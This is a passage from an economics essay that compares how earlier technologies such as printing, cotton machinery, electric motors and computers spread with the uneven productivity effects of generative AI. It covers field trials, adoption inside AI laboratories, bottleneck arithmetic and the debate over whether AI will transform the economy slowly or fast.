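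Weaker workers have gained most in some other settings. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff who received an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, staff resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced staff gained about 30 per cent, while the best hardly gained at all. The assistant had learned from the company's own support conversations, so it could pass on what the best staff did. Support agents also find out within minutes whether a suggestion has worked, whereas a shopkeeper who asks how to raise profits has to choose among many plausible answers and may wait months to find out.

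A later study suggests that a more carefully designed tool can reduce the need for users to choose well. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on an assistant based on GPT-4o that checked clinicians' notes and alerted them to likely mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Clinicians who had it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The clinics also trained staff and encouraged them to respond to the alerts, so the figures measure the combined effect of the assistant and that support. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

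The Kenyan business trial is good evidence that one model can produce opposite results for different users. But the trial used GPT-4, which was more than three years old by late 2026, and a newer model might ask the struggling shopkeeper about costs before recommending a discount. The trial is therefore weak evidence that less successful owners would be harmed by a 2026 model.

### Inside the AI laboratories

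The companies that build these models report much larger effects on their own work than most other firms do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company had AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The paper also found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools, so hiring better people can't be the whole explanation.

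In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to an October securities filing reported by Infobae, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. This does not make an engineer 45 times as productive, because much of the extra code may have little value and somebody still has to decide what to build.

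OpenAI (2026) described its own research in more detail in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November. It estimated that, without help, its agents finished 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. So even skilled people in one company, using the same models, got very different results on different kinds of task.

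Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and American adults who use AI at work how much time it saves on tasks it suits. Fifty-nine per cent of the staff said such a task took a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 per cent of the other workers. People often misjudge their own time savings, and Anthropic's staff have an obvious reason to think well of Claude, but a gap this large probably reflects some real difference in time saved.

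There are several possible explanations, and nobody has properly separated them. Laboratory staff sometimes use stronger models that have not been released to the public. Much of their work is programming, at which current models are especially good. OpenAI's median researcher also used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year, which very few employers would pay. The laboratories have also reorganised their work around agents, although even they are now short of time to review what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents, and hiring managers look more for judgement and independence than for technical knowledge. Junior people now make up a smaller share of the company's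 technical hires.

### Time since release

A laboratory's lead could last because of its people and methods, or other firms could match it a year later. Anthropic's history is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. If the company's estimates are right, Claude led almost none of its research in February 2026. A researcher who compared Anthropic in August with an equally capable firm six months behind would have found an enormous difference and might have attributed it to culture or talent.

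Following the same people over time helps to separate the two. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 16 experienced programmers real tasks from software projects they knew well and decided at random when they could use AI. Tasks took them 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR repeated the experiment with some of the same programmers and newer tools, and reported in February 2026 that tasks took about 18 per cent less time with AI. The later estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. It may also understate the time saved, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The change probably came from better models and more practice, since the programmers were doing the same kind of work.

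The Kenyan trial is the clearest case where time since release can't explain the difference, because both groups of owners had the same model for the same number of months, yet one gained and the other lost. The trial with young companies supports the same conclusion, since the firms differed mainly in whether someone had shown them how others used AI. Comparisons between countries are much weaker evidence, because countries differ both in their circumstances and in how long their people have had a model that works well in their language. Korea's rapid rise shows that a gap that seems to reflect national character can shrink within a year.

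### AI in national productivity figures

These gains are not yet clearly visible in any economy's overall productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of American productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

A rough calculation shows why even a real gain would be hard to see. Suppose half of all workers use AI, as in the Gallup poll from the end of 2025, and save 3 per cent of their time, as Danish users reported. If they put all of it into extra work, output per hour would rise by

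0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent

Over three years that is 0.5 percentage points a year, a little over half of the acceleration that computers helped to bring to the United States after 1995. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons. The calculation tends to overstate the gain, because the Danish figure comes from occupations that suit chatbots and workers do not turn every saved minute into output. But it could be too low for 2026, when agents can do whole tasks that chatbots could only help with in 2024.

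AI has affected American national income more clearly through construction. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised gross domestic product by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock-market boom. The effect is modest for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes on imports. It also doesn't measure yield, since building a data centre adds to national income whether or not anyone later gets useful work out of the models that run in it.

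## What explains the differences across the cases

Most people who gained little from these technologies had access to them. The Bombay mill owners bought the same machines as their Lancashire rivals, and the Kenyan shopkeepers who lost money with an AI adviser used the same one as those who made money.

| Case | What was the same | What differed | Main gap | Best-supported explanation | Evidence |
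|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in European cities | Press and metal type | Harbours, competing printers | Yield | Port merchants had more use for commercial textbooks | Moderate |
| Printing in China, Korea and the Ottoman Empire | Knowledge of movable type | Scripts, customers, role of the court | Intensity | Cost of type in China; unsettled elsewhere | Moderate for China, otherwise weak |
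| Cotton mills | British machinery | Machines per worker | Yield per worker | Bargaining over workloads, and partly management | Strong on the gap, weak on its cause |
| Factory motors | Motors | Price of power, age of buildings, wages | Intensity | Cheap power | Strong within the United States, weak between countries |
| Village electricity | Grid power | Demand for local goods, village size | Yield | Demand for something villagers could make | Good that it mattered, weak on how much |
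| Computers | Hardware and software | Hiring, promotion and pay | Yield, and in Italy also intensity | People management | Fairly strong |
| Generative AI | Often the same model | Internet access, users' judgement, firms' methods | Access and intensity between countries, yield between users | Knowing where to use it and which advice to follow | Fairly strong in trials, weak between countries |

Whether a gap is classed as one of intensity or yield depends partly on the measure. Comin and Mestieri treat the cotton gap as one of intensity because each Asian worker had fewer machines. It becomes a gap in yield if the measure is output per worker.

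### Faster adoption and wider gaps in use

A much larger set of data suggests that how much a country uses a technology usually matters more than when it arrives. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn collected data on 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. Comin and Mestieri took 25 of these technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet, and plotted each country's use of them over time. The curves have much the same shape everywhere. Late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and lower long-run use shifts it down. Comin and Mestieri could therefore estimate the delay and the level of use separately, after allowing for national income.

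On average, a technology reached a country 44 years after its invention. The delay ranged from 121 years for steam and motor ships to 7 for the internet. The next table gives the trends that Comin and Mestieri's estimates imply for 17 rich countries and for the rest of the world. Comin and Mestieri call the 17 countries Western, although the group includes Japan.

| Year of invention | Delay in Western countries | Delay elsewhere | Long-run use elsewhere (Western = 100) |
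|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 39 years | 88 years | 68 |
| 1900 | 21 years | 36 years | 44 |
| 1980 | 11 years | 15 years | 29 |

Poorer countries used to wait almost half a century longer than rich ones for a new technology, and now wait only a few years longer. But relative to rich countries, they use new technologies much less than they used old ones. Part of this gap in use reflects a lack of access within countries, because Comin and Mestieri's measure of use also falls when some villages have no power line. The trend is also loose, since a technology's date of invention accounts for only 13 per cent of the variation in use outside the West.

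Comin and Mestieri estimate that the late arrival of technology accounts for about 20 per cent of the differences in income between countries in 2000, and low use of it for more than half. These shares come from a model in which using more technology makes a country richer. Richer countries also buy more technology, so the model assumes that use rises in proportion to income. The trends look similar without that assumption, but the split between causes still depends on how accurate the model is.

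### Complementary assets

Missing complements best explain the differences where researchers could compare firms or places under one government. American factories near hydroelectric plants pulled ahead of similar ones farther away, and Indian villages got more from electricity where the price of guar, a crop, had soared. British businesses got more from computers after American companies bought them. National laws can't account for these differences, because they were the same for both groups in each comparison.

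But the complement differed each time, and it can be very specific. Comin and Mestieri cite a Canadian study in which finishing high school raised a worker's chance of using a computer at work by 37 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the use of computer-controlled machines. It is therefore too vague to say that a technology requires "skills".

Practical knowledge in a particular trade may explain some of the differences. Countries that had used more of an older technology tended to use more of its successor, even after Comin and Hobijn allowed for income, schooling and political institutions. Comin and other colleagues also found that, over centuries, a country's technology in one sector, such as transport, predicted its later technology in that sector. Most of the relationship remained after they allowed for everything that affected all the country's sectors equally.

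Cotton is the hardest case for this explanation. Bombay mills could buy the obvious complements along with their machines, yet they still needed far more workers than English mills did. Better management would probably have closed some of the gap, but nobody has identified a complement that explains most of it.

### Prices and demand

Chinese printers had good commercial reasons to carve woodblocks, and American factory owners paid more for labour and less for electricity than European ones did. In both cases, people with the same knowledge sensibly made different choices.

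Demand also affects how fast a technology spreads. Comin studied 22 manufacturing processes in Britain and found that they spread faster when the economy was above its long-run trend. Eight years after British firms began using numerically controlled lathes, only 7 per cent of potential users had them. A standard forecast that ignored the state of the economy would have put the figure at over 30 per cent. Once Comin allowed for eight years of weak demand, the forecast fell to 13 per cent.

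Clark calculates that cheap labour explains little of the overstaffing in Asian cotton mills. Prices also don't explain why American-owned businesses in Britain got more out of computers than other businesses there, since both faced the same prices and customers.

### Culture and effort

Clark's appeal to local culture is hard to reconcile with Japan's cotton mills, which improved rapidly after 1910 while India's did not. The political scientist David Kang thinks complacency since about 1990 helps explain Japan's slow growth, and notes that the number of Japanese students in the United States fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023. He may be right about recent attitudes. But if Japanese culture explains both the rapid improvement before 1940 and the stagnation after 1990, it must have changed a great deal in between, and we would need to know why.

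Culture is a more useful explanation when it means a specific practice that researchers can measure. Promoting managers for loyalty is arguably a cultural habit, and Italian firms that do it have probably gained less from computers as a result.

### Lobbies against new technologies

People who profit from an old technology may persuade a government to obstruct its replacement. This is hard to test because bribes and favours leave few records, but Comin and Hobijn (2005) tested it indirectly in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*.

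They reasoned that lobbying can succeed only if two conditions hold. The old technology must be nearly as good as the new one, or customers will switch regardless of regulation. Politicians must also be easy to influence, for example because the courts are weak or voters can't remove them. If lobbies matter, bad political institutions should slow a new technology more when the old one is nearly as good. If bad institutions slow technology only for other reasons, such as poor protection of property, they should slow new technologies about equally whether or not the old one is nearly as good.

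Railways in nineteenth-century China illustrate the argument. China had navigable rivers and canals, so boats were a reasonable substitute for trains. Boat owners, and officials who profited from shipping the rice tax by water, opposed the railways. The authorities refused permits or forced builders to use Chinese materials, and opponents blew up bridges. By 1899 China had only 829 kilometres of track, while Spain had 13 times as much on one-nineteenth of the land. Spain was also undemocratic for much of the period, but it had no useful waterways, so there were no boat owners to object.

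China was also poorer, and its rulers had reason to fear that foreign-built railways would bring foreign control, so the contrast is weaker evidence than the statistical test, which covers 20 technologies in 23 leading industrial countries over about two centuries. As predicted, military rule, weak courts and a lack of democracy slowed the adoption of technologies with a close rival more than the adoption of others. All 23 countries became rich, so the results may not apply to poorer ones, where lobbies could be stronger or could matter less than other obstacles.

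*Cross-Country Technology Adoption* (Comin and Hobijn, 2003) found that countries with effective legislatures had adopted less technology, although one might expect a working parliament to be good for business. Comin and Hobijn later explained this by arguing that an independent legislature is freer to do favours for established producers. This is plausible, but they could presumably have explained the opposite result just as easily.

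### Institutions as a cause of missing assets

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for research on institutions and prosperity, has a more general account of why governments turn down useful technology. His *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (2025) models a society of two groups, rich and poor, with a curve showing the highest living standard each can have, given the other's. A new technology or a better law can push the whole curve outwards, so that both groups could be better off. A change in bargaining power or taxes moves society along the curve, so one group gains at the other's expense.

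An elite may lose a profitable monopoly when a new technology arrives and have no practical way to recover the loss by taxing the winners. Acemoglu calls such people economic losers. Others are political losers, who would gain from the technology at first but fear that it will cost them power. The same reform often creates both kinds of loser.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an elite receives 10 a year. A new technology would raise this to 12, but after the first year there is an even chance that the elite loses power and receives only 6 a year after that. If it allows the technology, it gets 12 in the first year and an average of 9 in each later year, so it gains 2 at first and then loses an average of 1 a year. An elite that values next year's income at less than two-thirds of this year's will accept, and a more patient one will refuse. Far-sighted rulers can therefore be the worst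 obstacle, though rulers who feel secure have less to fear. Friedrich von Gentz, an adviser to the Habsburg government, said openly that the government did not want the masses to become "well-off and independent", because it could not then rule them.

Acemoglu's broad evidence comes from former European colonies. Europeans settled in large numbers where local diseases were less deadly to them, and he argues that settlers demanded property rights and a political voice, which their descendants kept. Using early settler death rates as an instrument for institutions, he estimates that institutions account for a substantial part of today's income differences among these countries, perhaps as much as half. But settlers also brought their schooling and trades, so this method can't easily separate the effect of institutions from that of the settlers' skills.

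Institutions and complementary assets overlap as explanations. Acemoglu counts public education as an institution, so a shortage of trained workers could support either one. It is more useful to ask what caused the shortage. When countries differed in their assets, institutions were often at least part of the cause. American factories got cheap power sooner once utilities were no longer regulated by town governments, and firms had better people management in countries with flexible employment laws. But harbours, hydroelectric sites and American owners were unevenly spread even within countries that had one set of laws.

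Institutions are a real competing explanation when a rule limits what people can do with a technology they already have. For example, Müteferrika's licence excluded religious books, so he would not have been allowed to publish them even with more type or better-trained printers.

Acemoglu also argues that small differences between institutions can have large effects when a disruptive technology appears. In the terms of the workshop example, the institutions and the technology are complements. Similarly, poor management in southern Europe seems to have mattered little for growth until computers arrived. Acemoglu thinks the effects of AI could also vary, depending on whether companies use it mainly to replace workers or to make them more productive.

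The Japanese cotton mills fit his framework less well. In the model, an elite that takes more of what workers produce discourages them from working, so output falls. But if Pseudoerasmus is right that Japan pulled ahead of Bombay because Japanese mill workers were less able to resist, then institutions that were worse for workers raised productivity, at least in one industry for a few decades.

### Jeffrey Ding's theory of rising powers

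The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the idea of complementary assets to competition between great powers. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that a country takes the lead more by spreading a general-purpose technology widely through its economy than by dominating invention in a few new industries, the explanation many scholars favor. Widespread adoption depends on "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that produce many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

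Britain had mechanics' institutes with evening lectures during the first industrial revolution. Germany later led in chemistry, but in Ding's account the United States overtook Britain because American manufacturers in many industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. Ding told a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he wanted to know how technology had contributed to Britain's rise, if it was the driving force, and that he was not offering a complete explanation.

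Japan is Ding's most useful case because it did not overtake the United States, as many Americans in the 1980s thought it would. Japanese companies excelled at the time in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review from the Foundation for American Innovation, Ding's explanation is that American businesses used computers more widely and could draw on far more software engineers and computer scientists.

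Population is one of at least two other explanations. Kang raises it in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed twice the output per head to match the size of the American economy. Ding answers that he is interested in efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close enough to be a real challenger. In the early 1990s its output per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. Even so, Japan would have found it very hard to take the lead, however many engineers it trained.

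The other explanation is that Japan's slump after 1990 slowed the spread of computers. Comin found that Japanese firms cut back on research and adopted new technology more slowly in the 1990s, and that Japan fell behind South Korea in its use of computers and the internet. A shortage of software engineers may have slowed adoption further, but weak demand would have discouraged investment anyway.

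The European evidence also raises doubt about whether skills explain the differences. Italian firms that wanted IT specialists had less trouble finding them than German firms did, and having more graduates did not explain why American-owned firms got more out of computers. Ding might reply that poorly managed firms don't look for engineers. In that case, training more engineers would not help much until management improved.

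Ding thinks the United States is "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI" than China. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but in his view it lags in software engineering and in how widely businesses use digital technology. He expects the balance of economic power to depend on how well each country spreads AI through its economy over several decades. He therefore thinks that American politicians worry too much about keeping inventions from China and that turning away Chinese students would be self-defeating.

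It is too early to test this prediction. Microsoft's figures on AI use don't help much, because they have limited coverage in parts of China, and having more chatbot users would not show that a country leads in productivity. Kang's point about population matters more for China than it did for Japan. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of the American output per head to have an economy of the same size. China could therefore end up with the larger economy even if Ding is right that AI will spread more effectively in the United States.

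Daniel Drezner's main complaint is that the theory is "purely retrospective", since nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding accepts that this is difficult but cites a method that searches patents for words associated with a technology and counts how many fields the matching patents come from. This could give an early sign that a technology is spreading widely, but it wouldn't show which country will benefit.

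### Few cases and flexible explanations

In Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen say Ding should specify which features make a training system effective before looking at the results, rather than inferring them "post hoc" from which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he has not specified them, and the problem applies well beyond his work.

Any comparison of these cases has the same weakness. Four explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but there are only six technologies to compare. The cases also differed in many other ways, including wars, tariffs and the abilities of the people involved. With so few cases, it is easy to find afterwards an explanation that fits them all.

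The cases also exaggerate how much a technology's effects usually vary, because historians and economists are drawn to sharp contrasts. Among Comin and Mestieri's 25 technologies, the average country used cars at only 32 per cent of the Western level after allowing for income. The figure for postal services was 83 per cent, but nobody has written much about why the post worked so similarly in so many countries.

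Large data sets only partly avoid this problem. Comin and Hobijn acknowledged in 2003 that all 23 countries in their data had eventually succeeded. Governments also tend not to count a technology until it becomes important. Most countries published no telephone figures until about 1900, more than 20 years after the telephone was invented. Inventions that never spread rarely appear in official statistics.

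## Whether AI will depend less on its setting

An AI model can write training material, suggest a new way to organise an office and program the software that connects the model to a firm's records, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory and a loom could not train a weaver. If AI can supply much of what its users lack, a badly run or remote firm might gain nearly as much from it as a well-run one, and the earlier cases would be a poor guide to its effects. The nearest precedent is printing, because presses produced the textbooks that taught young merchants commercial arithmetic.

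The best-known dispute about this began in 2025, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

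### AI as a supplier of its own complements

The AI Futures Project thinks AI is very easy to fit into existing work because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. A firm can also ask AI to do some of the work of fitting it in. But AI could have supplied only part of what was missing in the earlier cases.

| What users lacked | What AI could have supplied | What they would still have needed |
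|---|---|---|
| A factory layout suited to motors | A floor plan | Money for a new building |
| Good management in Mumbai mills | Records, analysis and reminders | An owner willing to act on them |
| Promotion by merit in Italian firms | Assessments of each employee | An owner willing to pass over a nephew |
| Buyers for what Indian villagers could make | Marketing advice | The buyers |
| Permission to print religious books in Istanbul | A well-drafted petition | The permission |

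The cotton trade is the closest historical test. Indian mills could buy advice and hire managers along with their machines, yet they still needed far more workers per machine than English mills. British managers could not make Bombay's workers accept heavier loads, and an AI system that plans work for other people to do could meet the same resistance. The comparison is weaker where AI does the whole task, because the owner then doesn't need workers to accept a heavier load.

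The recent trial with 515 young companies is also discouraging. All the founders could have asked a model where to use AI in their firms, yet those who saw examples from other firms found many more uses. The other founders either did not ask or did not get good enough answers.

AI companies still employ people to do this work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly to farmers, to help them use its models. OpenAI probably wouldn't pay for this if its models could do all of it. But models were much worse at long tasks in 2025, so this example is weak evidence of what they can do now.

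### Falling prices and remote delivery

The research group Epoch AI measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI is getting cheaper 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century to 1973, which implies that electricity's price fell by about 5 per cent a year.

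Cheap power was the thing American factories most clearly lacked for running electric motors, and hydroelectric plants helped only the factories near them. An AI model is useful much farther from its data centre. Price and distance should therefore hold back fewer users of AI than of electric motors.

However, the fall in price applies to a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running the best models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as they became larger and did more reasoning. A firm that wants the latest abilities may therefore pay more, even though last year's will soon cost almost nothing. A low price also doesn't guarantee much use. For example, Kenyan households with free electricity connections used very little power.

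Remote delivery may matter more than price, because it lets customers buy the finished work instead of the tool. Indian cotton mills got little out of their British looms, but Indian shoppers could buy cloth from Lancashire and benefit from the machinery without well-run mills nearby. Customers in a country with poor management could benefit in the same way if foreign companies sold them accounts, designs or translations made by AI. The profits and experience would go mostly to the country that did the work, so the setting would still affect who earned money from AI.

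### New firms

Even if established firms don't change, new ones built around AI may replace them, much as electric motors spread largely through new factories. The new firms would need only computers and customers, not a new factory, so the replacement could happen much faster.

Anthropic and OpenAI are extreme examples of companies organised around AI. Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* (2026) that Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. But revenue per employee exaggerates what the staff produce, because much of the revenue pays for computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Both companies also sell AI, so their success doesn't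 show that a law firm or builder organised in the same way would do as well.

Japanese mills won customers from Bombay mills that had failed to improve, but this took about 20 years. In modern Mumbai, barriers to entry seem to have protected badly run firms for longer. New firms are therefore most likely to weaken the historical pattern in trades that anyone can enter, such as marketing or software. They will have more difficulty in medicine or law, which require a licence.

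### The case for slow change

*AI as Normal Technology* separates four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor think each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in models won't necessarily cause a sudden change in the economy.

They argue that the limits are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. They collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimates of who will commit a crime. Most used simple, decades-old methods, because complicated models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. In one case, a tool made by the American health-software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.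 One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

Regulators and courts reinforce this caution. In the United States, medical devices need official approval, and doctors can be sued for malpractice if they follow bad advice. Such caution isn't always sensible. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise bans on legal advice from AI and people's resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

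In less dangerous work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect unwritten knowledge to slow AI down. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each company. Privacy rules can make this harder. Firms then need time to change jobs and routines, as factory owners did with motors. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expects slow change. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he suggests that the transformation could take a century and that society resists change more than in earlier periods.

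The factory evidence only partly supports this. Much of the 40-year delay came from waiting for cheap power, and factories near hydroelectric plants reorganised within about ten years. AI users don't have to wait for a power line, so their reorganisation may take closer to ten years than forty.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also shows how quickly a developer can remove a barrier to use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. The guide treats this as evidence that access is different from use, but it also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to such models automatically. The obstacle was that users had to select these models from a menu, and OpenAI could remove that step for everyone at once.

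### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a process takes 20 days, and AI does half of the work ten times as fast. That half now takes one day instead of ten, so the whole takes 11 days and runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the other ten days would remain, so the process could never run more than twice as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

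where p is the share of the original time that AI takes over and s is how many times faster AI does that share.

| Share AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Ceiling if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI takes over half of the remaining work, its share rises to 75 per cent and the maximum speed-up rises from two times to four. If AI does only half the work, doing that half 1,000 times faster instead of ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to just under 2. The share of the process that AI can take over therefore matters most.

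Both sides can use this result. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view by explaining why very fast models may have little effect on firms today. They add that earlier software has already sped up many of the easy parts, so AI's next speedups often won't affect the steps that hold the work back. But each halving of the remaining human work doubles the ceiling. If AI keeps taking over more steps, extrapolating from the small early gains will badly underestimate the later ones. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the last steps will be much harder to take over than the earlier ones.

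Cheaper AI also saves little when most of the cost lies elsewhere. If a report needs $1 of AI and $20 of an expert's time to check it, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total by only about 4 per cent. Similarly, motors saved factory owners coal, but coal was a very small part of their costs.

Those factories also show how people can get past the ceiling. The formula assumes that the process stays the same, but the large gains from motors came after owners rearranged the work. In medicine, clinical trials would still take years even if AI discovered drugs quickly, so Kapoor and colleagues think researchers should ask whether trials could be faster too, for example by doing more of the testing in computer simulations.

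As an invented example, suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4, which is only about 1.4 times faster. If AI also finds better candidates, so that twice as many pass their trials, the same number of trials will produce twice as many drugs. Each drug still takes 8.4 years, but medicine gains much more than it would from the speed-up alone.

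### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive users will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much lower figure from an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12 per cent of doctors used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The figures probably differ because "clinical decisions" is a much broader category and the surveys reached different doctors. We can learn little from either survey about how much doctors rely on the answers. Still, both include doctors who used chatbots before their hospitals had any formal system. Mill workers could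 not have adopted looms this way, because they could not have bought their own.

A few aggressive users don't necessarily change how everyone else works. In the Mumbai trial, better management spread to other plants owned by the same firms but seldom to other firms. Aggressive users will determine the overall pace of change only if others copy them or lose customers to them.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) suggests in *AI is not a normal technology* that developers can capture unwritten knowledge by paying people to record themselves at work and training models on the recordings. The customer-support trial partly supports this, since the AI assistant learned from a company's past conversations and passed on the habits of its best staff. But support work leaves a complete written record, and customers soon reveal whether an answer helped. It will be harder to learn from recordings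 of a manager who settles a dispute in a corridor, or whose decision proves wrong three years later.

The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the need for safety at every stage of road testing. The AI Futures Project blames software that learned too little from each hour on the road, noting that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. This is a reasonable answer about learning, but it doesn't address how to prove that a car is safe. Fatal crashes are rare, so a company has to test a car over a very long distance to show that it has fewer of them than human drivers, however quickly the car learned.

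The history of lobbying partly supports those who expect faster change. Comin and Hobijn found that weak political institutions slowed a new technology most when the old one was nearly as good. AI may therefore be harder for established professions to block if it becomes much better than the alternatives. But none of the technologies they studied threatened so many educated and well-organised professions at once.

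### AI research done by AI

The AI Futures Project's main argument depends on AI companies rather than ordinary firms. The project expects that within two to ten years AI will improve AI research, producing better models that improve it further. These companies face few regulations, employ some of the world's most skilled AI users and can use their own models before anyone else. A handful of laboratories could then make large advances even if most hospitals and factories had changed very little.

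The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a simple extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI carries out the research that improves AI, may be less than a year away.

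METR's estimate is uncertain. Depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other laboratories' models. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

The bottleneck formula allows a rough comparison with METR's figures. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research in August. If the rest took as long as before, research would run at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, even if Claude did its part instantly. This is close to METR's lower figure of 1.4. Claude also speeds up the research that people lead, so research could still run twice as fast, but most of the gain would have to come from that help.

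Other evidence suggests that the remaining human part is hard to replace. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

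The agents proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, but abandoned them after small, poorly designed tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats rather than changing their approach. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Poor judgement seems to have limited them more than a lack of time or money.

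Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also include Narayanan and Kapoor, who have a position in the dispute, much as METR's result depends on data from a company that sells AI. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol in a repeat. Stronger models have come out since, but Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of employees on tasks from its own work.

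These results are compatible with METR's. AI can speed up a laboratory a good deal by doing the engineering and running tests with clear answers, while people still choose the questions and decide when an answer is good enough. The earlier cases are of little help in judging this, because none of those technologies did much of the work of improving itself.

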